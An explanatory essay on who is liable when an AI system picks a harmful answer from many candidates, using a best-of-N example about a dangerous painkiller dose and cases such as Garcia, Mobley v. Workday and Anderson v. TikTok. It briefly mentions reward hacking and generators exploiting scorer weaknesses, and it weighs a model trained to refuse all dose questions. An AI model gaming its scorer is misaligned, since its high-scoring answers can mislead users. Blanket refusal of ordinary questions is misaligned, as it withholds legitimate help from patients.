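# Who is accountable when an AI system picks a harmful output from many candidates

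## How a system produces many candidates and picks one

A language model can answer the same question in many ways because each answer depends partly on chance. Many AI systems use this variation by generating several possible outputs for a single request and scoring them with a separate model. The system then shows the user the output with the best score, or acts on it. AI companies use this method to get better code and answers to hard questions. Search engines and social networks were ranking candidates in a similar way long before chatbots became popular.

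When the chosen output harms someone, it is not obvious who should be held accountable. One company may have built the model that wrote the harmful text, another the model that scored it above the alternatives, and a third may have combined the two and offered the result to the public. The first could argue that its model also wrote harmless answers, which the system discarded. The second could argue that its model wrote none of the text, and the third that it bought both parts from specialists. Courts have long experience with products that combine several firms' parts, but much less with products in which one part chooses among the outputs of another.

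### From request to answer

Each possible output is a candidate, and the model that produces the candidates is the generator. Suppose a user types a question into a chat assistant. The system sends the question to the generator N times and gets back N candidates. The operator sets N in advance. The candidates differ because the generator writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two candidates can therefore begin with the same words and end with different advice.

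Next comes a safety filter, which rejects candidates that it classes as unsafe. It may be another AI model, a set of fixed rules, or both. A scorer then gives every remaining candidate a number meant to reflect its quality. Engineers also call this component a reward model, a verifier or a ranker. Last, a rule turns the numbers into one output. Scorer and rule together form the selector. If the rule is simply to return the candidate with the highest score, the procedure goes by the name best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write it in one line, here with the request made explicit:

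ŷ = argmax r̂(x, yᵢ), over i = 1, …, N

The system generates N candidates, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Here x is the request, yᵢ is candidate number i, and r̂(x, yᵢ) is that candidate's score as a reply to x. "Argmax" selects the candidate with the highest score, and ŷ is the output that the user sees. If a filter runs first, the system compares only the candidates that the filter accepted.

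The hat over the r marks the score as an estimate of the answer's true quality, which Sriraman and Block write as r*. Software can sometimes check true quality directly, for example by running a program against a full set of tests. No such check exists for a summary or a piece of medical advice, so the system has to use a learned scorer instead. Sriraman and Block prove that, under fairly mild conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does as well as any method of this kind can, where success means how often the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the generator. The main condition is that the scorer mostly agrees with true quality when it compares two typical answers. Someone has to choose N, and if they set it too high, the procedure can return bad answers that score high, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

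Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the winner. A candidate may win because it is good or only because the others in the batch were worse. If all sixteen answers are bad, the formula still returns one of them, unless the operator adds a minimum score or a rule that passes the question to a person.

A similar problem arises when a filter rejects every candidate. In a coding agent from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, the candidates are patches (proposed changes to a program), and the filter runs regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what worked before. If every patch fails, the agent passes them all to the selector. This is sensible for code, since a correct patch may fail some of the tests. But if a safety filter used the same fallback, the selector could pick an answer that the filter had rejected.

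### Where companies use it

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. It can go toward one longer chain of reasoning or several attempts in parallel. Parallel attempts have become a selling point of more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the ordinary thinking model run with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro in the same terms. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) attributes the benchmark results of Deep Think, a mode for AI Ultra subscribers, to exploring several hypotheses in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced GPT-6 Astra Pro in September 2026 for the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but the Pro label alone does not establish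 that the model uses parallel test-time compute.

The phrase "parallel test-time compute" also doesn't establish that a product runs best-of-N in the strict sense, since a system can instead write a new answer from its drafts or take a vote. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) mentions majority voting, checking by a second copy of the model, and a learned scoring function. With a learned scorer and the equivalent of 256 samples per question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a test of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic did not include the method in the model it released at the time but continued to research it.

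Makers of coding tools have published more detail about how this selection works. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times on each of 500 real software problems. OpenHands discarded patches that failed tests, then submitted the remaining patch that a "critic model" scored highest. A single attempt solved 60.6% of the problems, and the best of five solved 66.4%. The developers trained the critic on records of earlier attempts, labeling each 1 if the finished code passed its tests and 0 if it did not. They also gave the label to the earlier steps in each attempt, reducing it by 1% for each step back from the end. The critic therefore learns to predict whether code will pass tests, and the code's safety affects the training labels only to the extent that the tests check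 for it.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can ask for up to four attempts at a cloud task. OpenAI's *Command line options* labels the setting "best-of-N" and puts the default at one. The name is a little misleading because the user picks the best attempt. When OpenAI introduced the feature for paying users in 2025, it invited them to look through the responses and choose the best approach themselves, according to the announcement reproduced in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

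The code editor Cursor also left the choice to the user at first, but later began recommending a solution. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* introduced up to eight agents working in parallel on one prompt, each in its own copy of the code. In a thread on the company's forum, *What's the new Cycle Agent Count option?*, one reply suggested trying different models and keeping the best answer, and another user asked whether a "senior" model could do the comparing. Version 2.2 added a similar feature. Once all the agents have finished, the software evaluates every solution, recommends one, and attaches a comment explaining why. The user can still take another solution, but somebody who used eight agents to save time may not read the other seven.

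Search autocomplete works the same way with older technology. When someone types the first letters of a query, the search engine collects possible completions, largely from other people's searches. It removes those that its policies forbid, ranks the rest and displays a few. A social media feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, then ranks them by predictions such as how likely the user is to click, reply or keep watching. In a feed, human authors supply the candidates, and the output is an ordered list instead of a single item. Courts heard cases about both kinds of system years before anyone sued over a chatbot, so those rulings matter for newer systems.

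### The scorer in training

A scorer can also shape a generator before any user arrives. The two uses are easy to confuse, because one scorer may serve for both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual model of such comparisons, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request:

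P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is one half. If A leads by two points, it is about 88%. Developers find the scores that best fit the recorded choices, then adjust the generator so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, training can produce a generator that exploits the scorer's weaknesses.

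Developers can remove a training scorer once training ends. Its effects remain in the generator, so a fault in the scorer reaches the public as a fault of the generator, and no list of rejected candidates exists for any particular answer a user later receives. When a scorer is used at answering time, the system generates a batch of candidates for each request, and the scorer gives a number to each candidate that reaches it. An operator that kept these records can produce them. A fault in this scorer is a separate event in a separate component, which may come from a different company.

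### Who supplies the parts

In the simplest arrangement, one company runs every layer, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.5 Pro, but the layers are still distinct. The rates of unsafe output in the GPT-5.5 card describe the model by itself. For instance, OpenAI estimates that reviewing software would flag about 0.056% of conversation turns as possible breaches of the harassment policy before any other safeguard acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help, in tests that leave out the classifiers that guard it in production. OpenAI treats the safety results of GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could change the risk. The GPT-5.5 results are a fair starting point, but picking one output from many can make harm more or less likely than a single draw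 would.

OpenHands used a generator made by Anthropic and built its own critic from Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. It then published the critic for anyone to download. If another firm builds the critic into its own product, OpenHands may never learn which generator's outputs the critic is ranking.

*ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts further. The software is a gateway between an application and a language model. A developer replaces one web address in the application, and the gateway then applies the selection procedure and returns a single answer. The new address specifies both the strategy and the scorer. Some scorers need only the generator's text, so the generator's maker does not have to be involved. The gateway includes a viewer for inspecting past choices, and one of its published screens shows how little the scores of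 selected and rejected candidates can differ. At the first step of a partly written answer, all four candidates score 0.998, and the software has selected the one at the top of the list.

### The clinic's assistant

Consider an invented case. A clinic's website has a chat assistant for patients. Company G supplies the generator. Company S supplies the scorer, which predicts how helpful people will find an answer. Deployer D, a software firm, combines the two, adds a safety filter, sets N at 16 and runs the assistant. One evening a patient with weak kidneys asks how much of a painkiller she can take. The generator produces 16 answers. The one with the highest score recommends a dose that is dangerous for her, the filter has let it through, and D's system shows it. She follows the advice and ends up in hospital. (The clinic may owe its patients duties of its own under medical law, which the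 example leaves aside.)

The patient's risk can depend heavily on the scorer. Assume that on this question the generator recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of draws, that the draws are independent, and that the filter catches nothing. With a single draw, her risk is 1%. With 16 draws, the chance that at least one answer is dangerous is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If D's system picked among the 16 at random, her risk would still be 1%, which is the random-choice baseline. With the same generator, a scorer that always ranked dangerous answers last would cut her risk to practically zero, and one that always ranked them first would raise it to about 15%.

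The patient sees only the answer on her screen, and she cannot tell from it whether the other fifteen were safe or just as bad.

### What a court would ask, and what it would not

Her lawyer would probably consider two kinds of claim. The first is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this failure caused her injury. The argument would be about the companies' conduct, such as whether D tested the finished assistant on questions about doses and whether S told its customers that it had never tested the scorer on medical text.

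Under strict product liability, a company must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every care. The defect can be a manufacturing fault in one item, poor warnings or instructions, or a flaw in the design, which every copy shares. Most software faults fit naturally under design, since the copies are alike. Some courts ask whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and others ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. For the clinic's assistant, a safer design might send every question about doses to a pharmacist. Lawyers have argued over whether software is a "product", and the answer varies by country.

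Under either claim the patient has to prove causation. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an act or fault is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test should be applied to a specific fault, by asking whether the patient would have escaped injury if D had tested the assistant on doses, or if S's scorer had ranked that answer lower. It isn't useful to point out that the assistant would not exist without D, because the same is true of every product and its seller. Whether a lower ranking would have prevented the injury depends on which answer would have come up instead. If that answer was just as dangerous, correcting the ranking of the first one would have changed nothing. More than one party's fault can meet the test, since a harm can have several necessary causes.

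Foreseeability limits a company's liability for negligence to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have anticipated. D could easily have anticipated that patients would ask a clinic about doses. What S could have anticipated depends on what it knew about its customers and the use for which it sold the scorer.

Liability is narrower than accountability. A court decides whether somebody owes the patient compensation. People also expect whoever runs or supplies such a system to explain what went wrong, correct it and warn others who use the same part, and these duties can fall on a company that owes the patient nothing. S might win in court and still be the only party able to find out why its scorer ranked a dangerous dose highest. D might pay a settlement without admitting anything or changing the assistant, which would leave the next patient with weak kidneys who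 asks the same question at the same risk.

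## The case for holding the maker of the generator responsible

In the clinic case, the argument against company G begins with the fact that a selector can only return an answer the generator has produced. If none of the 16 answers had recommended a dangerous dose, even a badly faulty scorer could not have shown one to the patient.

Let p be the chance that a single draw is dangerous for a given request, and assume again that the draws are independent. Then for any filter, any scorer and any rule:

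P(dangerous output) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N

The right-hand side is the chance that at least one of the N candidates is dangerous, which was about 15% in the clinic case. If G retrains its model and cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, this upper bound falls to about 1.6%, and nothing S or D does to the selection can raise the patient's risk above it. A better scorer from S could protect her just as well, but only in products that use it, while G's repair could protect every product built on the model, including those G doesn't know about.

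G also had the most control over p. G chose the training data, ran the safety training that makes a model less likely to give dangerous answers, and decided when to start selling the model. D could test the finished model and write instructions for it, but did not choose what went into it. Researchers have found that even a neutral scorer can amplify a bias already in the candidates, so a small fault in the generator may grow.

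None of this is enough to make G liable. The model is meant to produce text, so the patient would need to name something G did wrong, such as releasing the model without testing its advice on painkillers for people with kidney disease. She would then have to show that proper testing would have led to a different answer.

### Negligence in building and releasing a model

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main legal basis for suing developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that often serve as generators. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to these developers under existing US law. Product liability might apply too, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

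One of Ramakrishnan's main reasons is that negligence covers more conduct than product liability, which usually depends on a commercial sale or distribution. A developer can be careless without selling anything, for instance by using a risky model internally, failing to protect it from theft, or giving it away. The other main reason is that people who never pay the developer can still benefit from its model. A company that had to pay for every injury, however careful it had been, might withhold useful functions. For example, G could train its model to refuse all questions about doses. This would reduce p almost to zero, but patients with ordinary questions would lose a source of help. In a negligence case, a court can consider that loss when it decides what reasonable care required.

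Ramakrishnan also identifies two gaps in negligence law, which requires care against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent might therefore have no claim, even if the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. The patient does not need this change, because her injury is physical. A customer might need it if a sales system drafted 16 pitches and picked the most persuasive, which happened to be fraudulent.

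The other gap concerns proof. Ramakrishnan expects that people with serious claims could usually find evidence of carelessness, but the expense of finding it may force them to settle for less or deter them from suing. The proposed remedy is a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury find that the developer was careless based only on a model's clearly flawed behavior. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. A malfunction might mean behavior that would be a crime if a person did it, behavior that violates society's clear safety expectations, or behavior that the developer specifically intended to prevent.

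Selection weakens that inference. When a chatbot draws only one answer, that answer is a fair sample of what the model does. The clinic's assistant showed the answer that S's scorer ranked highest out of 16, which the model may write only once in a hundred draws. The bad answer alone could show that the assistant malfunctioned, but to show that the generator did, the patient would want the rejected candidates or a set of fresh draws. A court could reasonably infer carelessness by D from the answer alone and still ask for more evidence before inferring carelessness by G.

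Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, connect liability more closely to engineering. They examine defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. A language model can make a false accusation that appears nowhere in its training data. ChatGPT 3.5, for example, produced the false claim that Lemley was liable for misappropriating trade secrets, but version 4.0 did not. A generator's maker can deliver this sort of improvement to many users at once.

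Henderson and colleagues also consider Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. A system that only quotes web pages probably has a better claim to that protection than one that writes its own text. They discuss design choices such as pretraining, document retrieval, learning from human feedback, and processing when the system answers. In the clinic case, G controls the pretraining and feedback, while D controls much of the processing when a patient asks a question. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in specific safety mechanisms. Their position supports a claim against G if G left a workable safeguard out of training, but it could also support a claim against D for choosing a poor filter.

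### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An early US lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot tested whether a company can be liable for technology used in another company's app. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played fictional characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed the language model LaMDA at Google before they left and set up the company.

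In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. At that stage a court must treat the facts in the complaint as true, so the ruling establishes only that Garcia had a plausible case. She alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI and supplied computing services that the product could not have existed without. She also alleged that the language model's humanlike manner was a defect, which led her son, Sewell, to read too much into its words.

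The court also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. She cited Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models and services Google had tailored to the startup's needs. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the court was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

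The ruling contains a limit that could help other model makers. The court reasoned that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. Publishing a method that another company later uses would therefore not count as supplying a component. G's position is weaker because it supplied the model that wrote the dangerous answer.

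Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants settled before a jury could decide whether Google had supplied a defective part. Google had denied creating any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

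*Garcia* gives some support to a claim against G because it distinguishes the maker of a model from the company that offers an app to the public. But the court did not consider generating replies separately from selecting them. Its reasoning about Google depended on who had built the model and how closely Google had worked with the startup, and would have been the same if the app had chosen each reply from 20 candidates.

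### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. The suit has ten counts. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims.

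On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed out new models with too little safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

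OpenAI, the company in these suits, supplied the whole product. It made the models behind ChatGPT, added the safeguards and offered the service to the public. If ChatGPT gave somebody dangerous advice, a court can hold OpenAI responsible without deciding whether the fault lay in the model, a filter or a scorer. A win for the states would therefore do little to establish whether a company that sold only a generator would be responsible.

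The claims about deception could still matter to such a company, because they depend on what a business told the public about its product. If G advertised its model as safe for medical use while its own tests showed a 1% rate of dangerous advice on painkillers, G could face a similar accusation whatever S's scorer did.

### The AI LEAD Act

Some proposals in Congress would make the developer's responsibility explicit. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley said of AI agents that cause serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress at the same hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Hawley's latest bill, introduced with Senator Chris Murphy, covers hacking by AI agents. It would make AI firms liable for reckless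 design, but it would also make users liable for reckless deployment.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced on September 29, 2025, covers a much wider range of harm. It would let individuals, states and the federal government sue an AI developer on any of four grounds:

- careless design that caused the harm
- a careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
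- an express promise about the product that turned out to be untrue
- a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took all possible care

The definition of design closely matches the choices that G controls. It includes selecting training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. G could not avoid liability simply because nobody at the company intended the model to give bad advice about doses. In a design claim, the patient would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. She could try comparing G's model with a version that had further safety training on medicines.

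The bill would also help claimants who cannot identify the exact fault. A court could infer that a defect caused the harm if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of something else. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. Because of the word "solely", G could not defeat the inference just by showing that S's scorer had also contributed.

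Its rules for deployers are much narrower. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the system or made a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, and that altered the system's purpose, use, function or design. Putting G's model into a best-of-16 procedure might not qualify, because companies that sell models know that customers sample them repeatedly. If D had no other liability under the bill, the court would have to dismiss D from the case if D asked, as long as G was a party, subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay.

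But the bill does not distinguish generators from selectors. An "artificial intelligence system" includes any software that uses machine learning or similar methods to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions. G's model, S's scorer and D's finished assistant all fit that definition. Because a developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system, D could also count as a developer. The patient might then have a claim against all three, and the court would still have to decide whose product was defective and whether the defect caused her injury.

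The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee when it was introduced. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, makes a similar division between developers and deployers.

### Small failure rates and many draws

A general-purpose model has a small chance of writing almost anything, and Henderson and colleagues note that foundation models rarely come with a theoretical guarantee that their outputs are safe. The maker can therefore reduce the rate of harmful outputs but probably cannot make it zero. If the maker is responsible because a harmful output must be generated before it can be picked, then the maker is responsible for every failure, however rare.

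Drawing many candidates makes this harder for G to manage. If G brings the rate of dangerous answers to the patient's question down to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates is dangerous is about 0.16%. That chance rises to about 2.5% with 256 candidates, roughly the number Anthropic used in its research on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to about 9.5% with 1,000. How much this increase matters depends on the scorer, and G may not know how good its customer's scorer is or how many candidates the customer draws.

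G could have foreseen the practice without knowing the exact number of candidates. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all used or studied parallel attempts. A company selling a generator in 2026 should expect some customers to draw many candidates and rank them. If it markets the model to clinics, it should also expect questions about medicines. Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California law also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

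G could respond by publishing failure rates and warning customers how the risk can rise with N, but averages over all requests would help only a little. For example, OpenAI estimated a 0.056% rate of flagged harassment for GPT-5.5. If every request carried that same risk, 16 independent draws would contain at least one flagged answer about 0.9% of the time. If instead all the risk came from 0.56% of requests, each with a 10% chance of a flagged answer per draw, the average would still be 0.056%, but 16 draws for one of those requests would contain at least one flagged answer about 81% of the time. The clinic needs the rate for questions about painkillers and kidney disease, preferably at several values of N, and the average for the whole model could be very different.

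G's license could also cap the number of draws, forbid medical use without review by a pharmacist, or require customers to test their scorer on medical text before launch. When the model runs on G's own servers, G may be able to spot repeated requests and enforce the cap. Such terms would be evidence that G took care, especially if G enforced them. They would be less convincing if G banned medical use in the small print while selling to hospitals. The AI LEAD Act would make a term in a contract with a deployer unenforceable if it unreasonably limited liability for harm, so G could use a license to define the intended use but not to sign away the patient's claim.

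These replies make G's responsibility more reasonable, but they also give G a reason not to test its model. A company that measures how often its model gives dangerous advice creates evidence that a claimant can use against it. Without outside checks, G might be safer in court if it never ran the test that would have protected the patient. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks while society relies heavily on them to find those risks. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can fully solve this, and calls for regulation that lets government bodies or independent experts check a developer's work before anyone is hurt.

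### Models that anyone can download

Holding the maker responsible becomes harder when it releases its model for anyone to download. The maker may be a company that the patient cannot sue because it is abroad or bankrupt, or a loose group of volunteers with no money. One repair also no longer protects every product, because the maker can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on other people's computers. Anyone who has the old version can keep using it, or retrain it in ways that weaken its safety training.

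Negligence can apply to the decision to release such a model even if the developer charges nothing, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability. A maker that cannot recall a model has more reason to test it thoroughly before release. The court's comment about public technology in *Garcia* does not rule out a negligence claim, because it concerned whether Google became a component supplier by making similar technology public. A company that releases a complete model, by contrast, has given others the actual component used in their products.

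The AI LEAD Act would address the problem of developers who cannot be sued or cannot pay. Before making its system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. If the developer were insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer and could then try to recover the money from it. If D had built the clinic's assistant on a free model from a company that no longer existed, the patient could still seek compensation from D, but D would probably have nobody to recover the money from.

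## The case for holding whoever selects responsible

Suppose the generator wrote 16 answers for the clinic's patient and only one was dangerous. D's system had fifteen harmless answers to show her, but the selector put the dangerous one on her screen. Generators write plenty of bad answers that nobody reads, so on this view, the party responsible for the injury is whoever chose to show her this one.

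A harmless alternative is usually available. If the draws are independent, the chance that all N answers are dangerous is p^N, where p is again the chance that a single answer is dangerous. Even if the generator gave dangerous advice four times out of five, only about 2.8% of batches of 16 would contain no safe answer. The argument fails when the generator has learned something false and keeps repeating it. If it states the wrong maximum dose 99% of the time, about 85% of batches contain no safe answer for even a perfect scorer to pick.

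In the batch with one dangerous answer, a random pick would have shown it to her about 6% of the time. S's scorer ranked it first, so D's system was certain to show it. That doesn't prove the scorer makes patients less safe overall, because it may avoid dangerous answers to most other questions. Finding out takes an experiment that swaps one scorer for another.

### Building a scorer and running one

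"Whoever selects" can mean two companies. S built the scorer, so it chose the example answers, recruited people to rate them and told the raters what to look for. D runs the selector and decides which questions go through it, how many candidates it compares and whether a question goes to a pharmacist instead when the top score is low. A third company could run the selector as a service, using a gateway like ThinkBooster. That company could see every question, candidate and score, unlike a company that only publishes a scorer for download.

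The operator can be held responsible mainly because it controls how the scorer is used. It can change the rule, or stop using the scorer for dose questions, the day somebody complains. The case against S depends more on what S could have foreseen. If its raters had no medical training and liked clear, specific replies, S had reason to expect its scorer to rank a confident wrong dose above advice to ask a pharmacist. A customer that sees only a number for each answer may not discover this unless S warns it.

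### Liability after notice

In May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned a Cologne ruling that had favored Google in a case about autocomplete. An entrepreneur who sold dietary supplements and cosmetics had complained that Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud" when someone typed his name. According to JD Supra's *German Court Holds Google Responsible*, he said that he had no involvement with Scientology and that nobody had ever accused him of fraud.

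Google argued that the words came from its users. The court replied that Google's own program had analyzed their searches, linked the words and presented the result. Husovec (2013), in *Liability for Algorithm Design & Big Data (Google Auto-complete)*, translates the key passage and explains that the suggestions therefore counted as Google's own content, so Google lost the protection that German law gave to companies that only transmit or store other people's information.

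But the court did not make Google liable for every defamatory suggestion. Developing the software was a legitimate business activity, and a defamatory pairing could arise only from users' searches. Google could therefore be at fault only for failing to prevent what it reasonably could have. According to WILMap's summary, *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but once it knew that a suggestion violated someone's rights, it had to stop showing the suggestion and take special care to protect that person from further violations.

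Husovec reads the judgment as concerning injunctions (orders to stop), not compensation, while WILMap lists damages among the possible remedies. According to a reader's comment below Husovec's article, a French supreme court ruling from about the same time cleared Google over the same technology because automatic predictions did not express any intention of the search engine.

A duty that begins with notice could protect later patients, but it would do little for the first one who gets a dangerous dose, since the operator may learn of the problem only from her injury. The duty is also easier to carry out for a two-word suggestion than for medical advice. Google can block "fraud" after one man's name, but a generator can express the same wrong dose in hundreds of ways. To comply effectively, the operator would have to retrain or replace the scorer, tighten the filter, or send all such questions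 to a person.

### Harm that lies in the ranking

Two US cases come closer to isolating the selector, because nobody claimed that the things it ranked were harmful in themselves.

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes three practices it challenged in *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by characteristics such as race and religion. It offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's chosen group. Its delivery algorithm selected which members of the advertiser's audience would see an ad, based partly on race, national origin and sex.

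Meta's delivery algorithm is the closest match to a selector. Investigators at the Department of Housing and Urban Development found that Meta's machine learning kept housing ads from some users even when the advertiser had sought a diverse audience. A lawful ad meant for everyone could still end up with a discriminatory audience, and only Meta could correct that.

Meta agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads, build a new delivery system and give an outside reviewer the information needed to check it. The new system, the Variance Reduction System, was meant to reduce differences between the audience an advertiser chose and the people who saw the ad. The Justice Department later announced that the parties had agreed on targets for it, with court oversight until June 27, 2026. Meta also paid $115,054, the highest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed. That amount was trivial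 for Meta, but the settlement changed how the selector worked. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether the government had proved discrimination.

The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* supplies software that ranks and screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that the software screened him out unfairly, as described in Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Because Workday does not hire the applicants itself, Mobley's lawyers argue that it acted as the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, supported that argument. The federal trial court in California let the theory proceed, partly to avoid a loophole in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

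In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a group claim by applicants aged 40 and over. The judge reasoned that sorting and ranking applicants created a unified policy and that a ranking could amount to a hiring recommendation, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let applicants sue over a practice that is neutral on its face but harms older people more. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that the March 6 order changed little. The law firm Duane Morris describes a June 2026 decision on Workday's motion to dismiss as important but not a final ruling on the merits. None of these orders found that the software had discriminated against anyone.

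S would be in a similar position if it ran its scorer for many customers. The agency theory may not apply far beyond employment cases, because it grew out of laws about employers, but the patient would not need it, since she could sue S for its own carelessness. The court's concern about a loophole in *Mobley* is more useful here. If ranking software effectively makes a recommendation, its supplier cannot count on escaping liability just because the customer had the final say.

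### A recommendation as the platform's own speech

The main obstacle to suing American platforms over their rankings is Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of other people's information. In most of the recent cases, courts have had to consider whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or is the platform's own conduct.

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You Page, the feed that TikTok assembles for each user. The challenge encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. Nylah tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, alleged that TikTok knew that the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was showing it to children, and that several had already died.

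The Third Circuit revived the case in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024) after a trial court dismissed it under Section 230. The appeals court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year about state laws restricting how platforms moderate and arrange posts. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a feed that reflects a platform's editorial judgments as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that the same feed must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230. Anderson's suit over TikTok's recommendation therefore did not concern information "provided by another".

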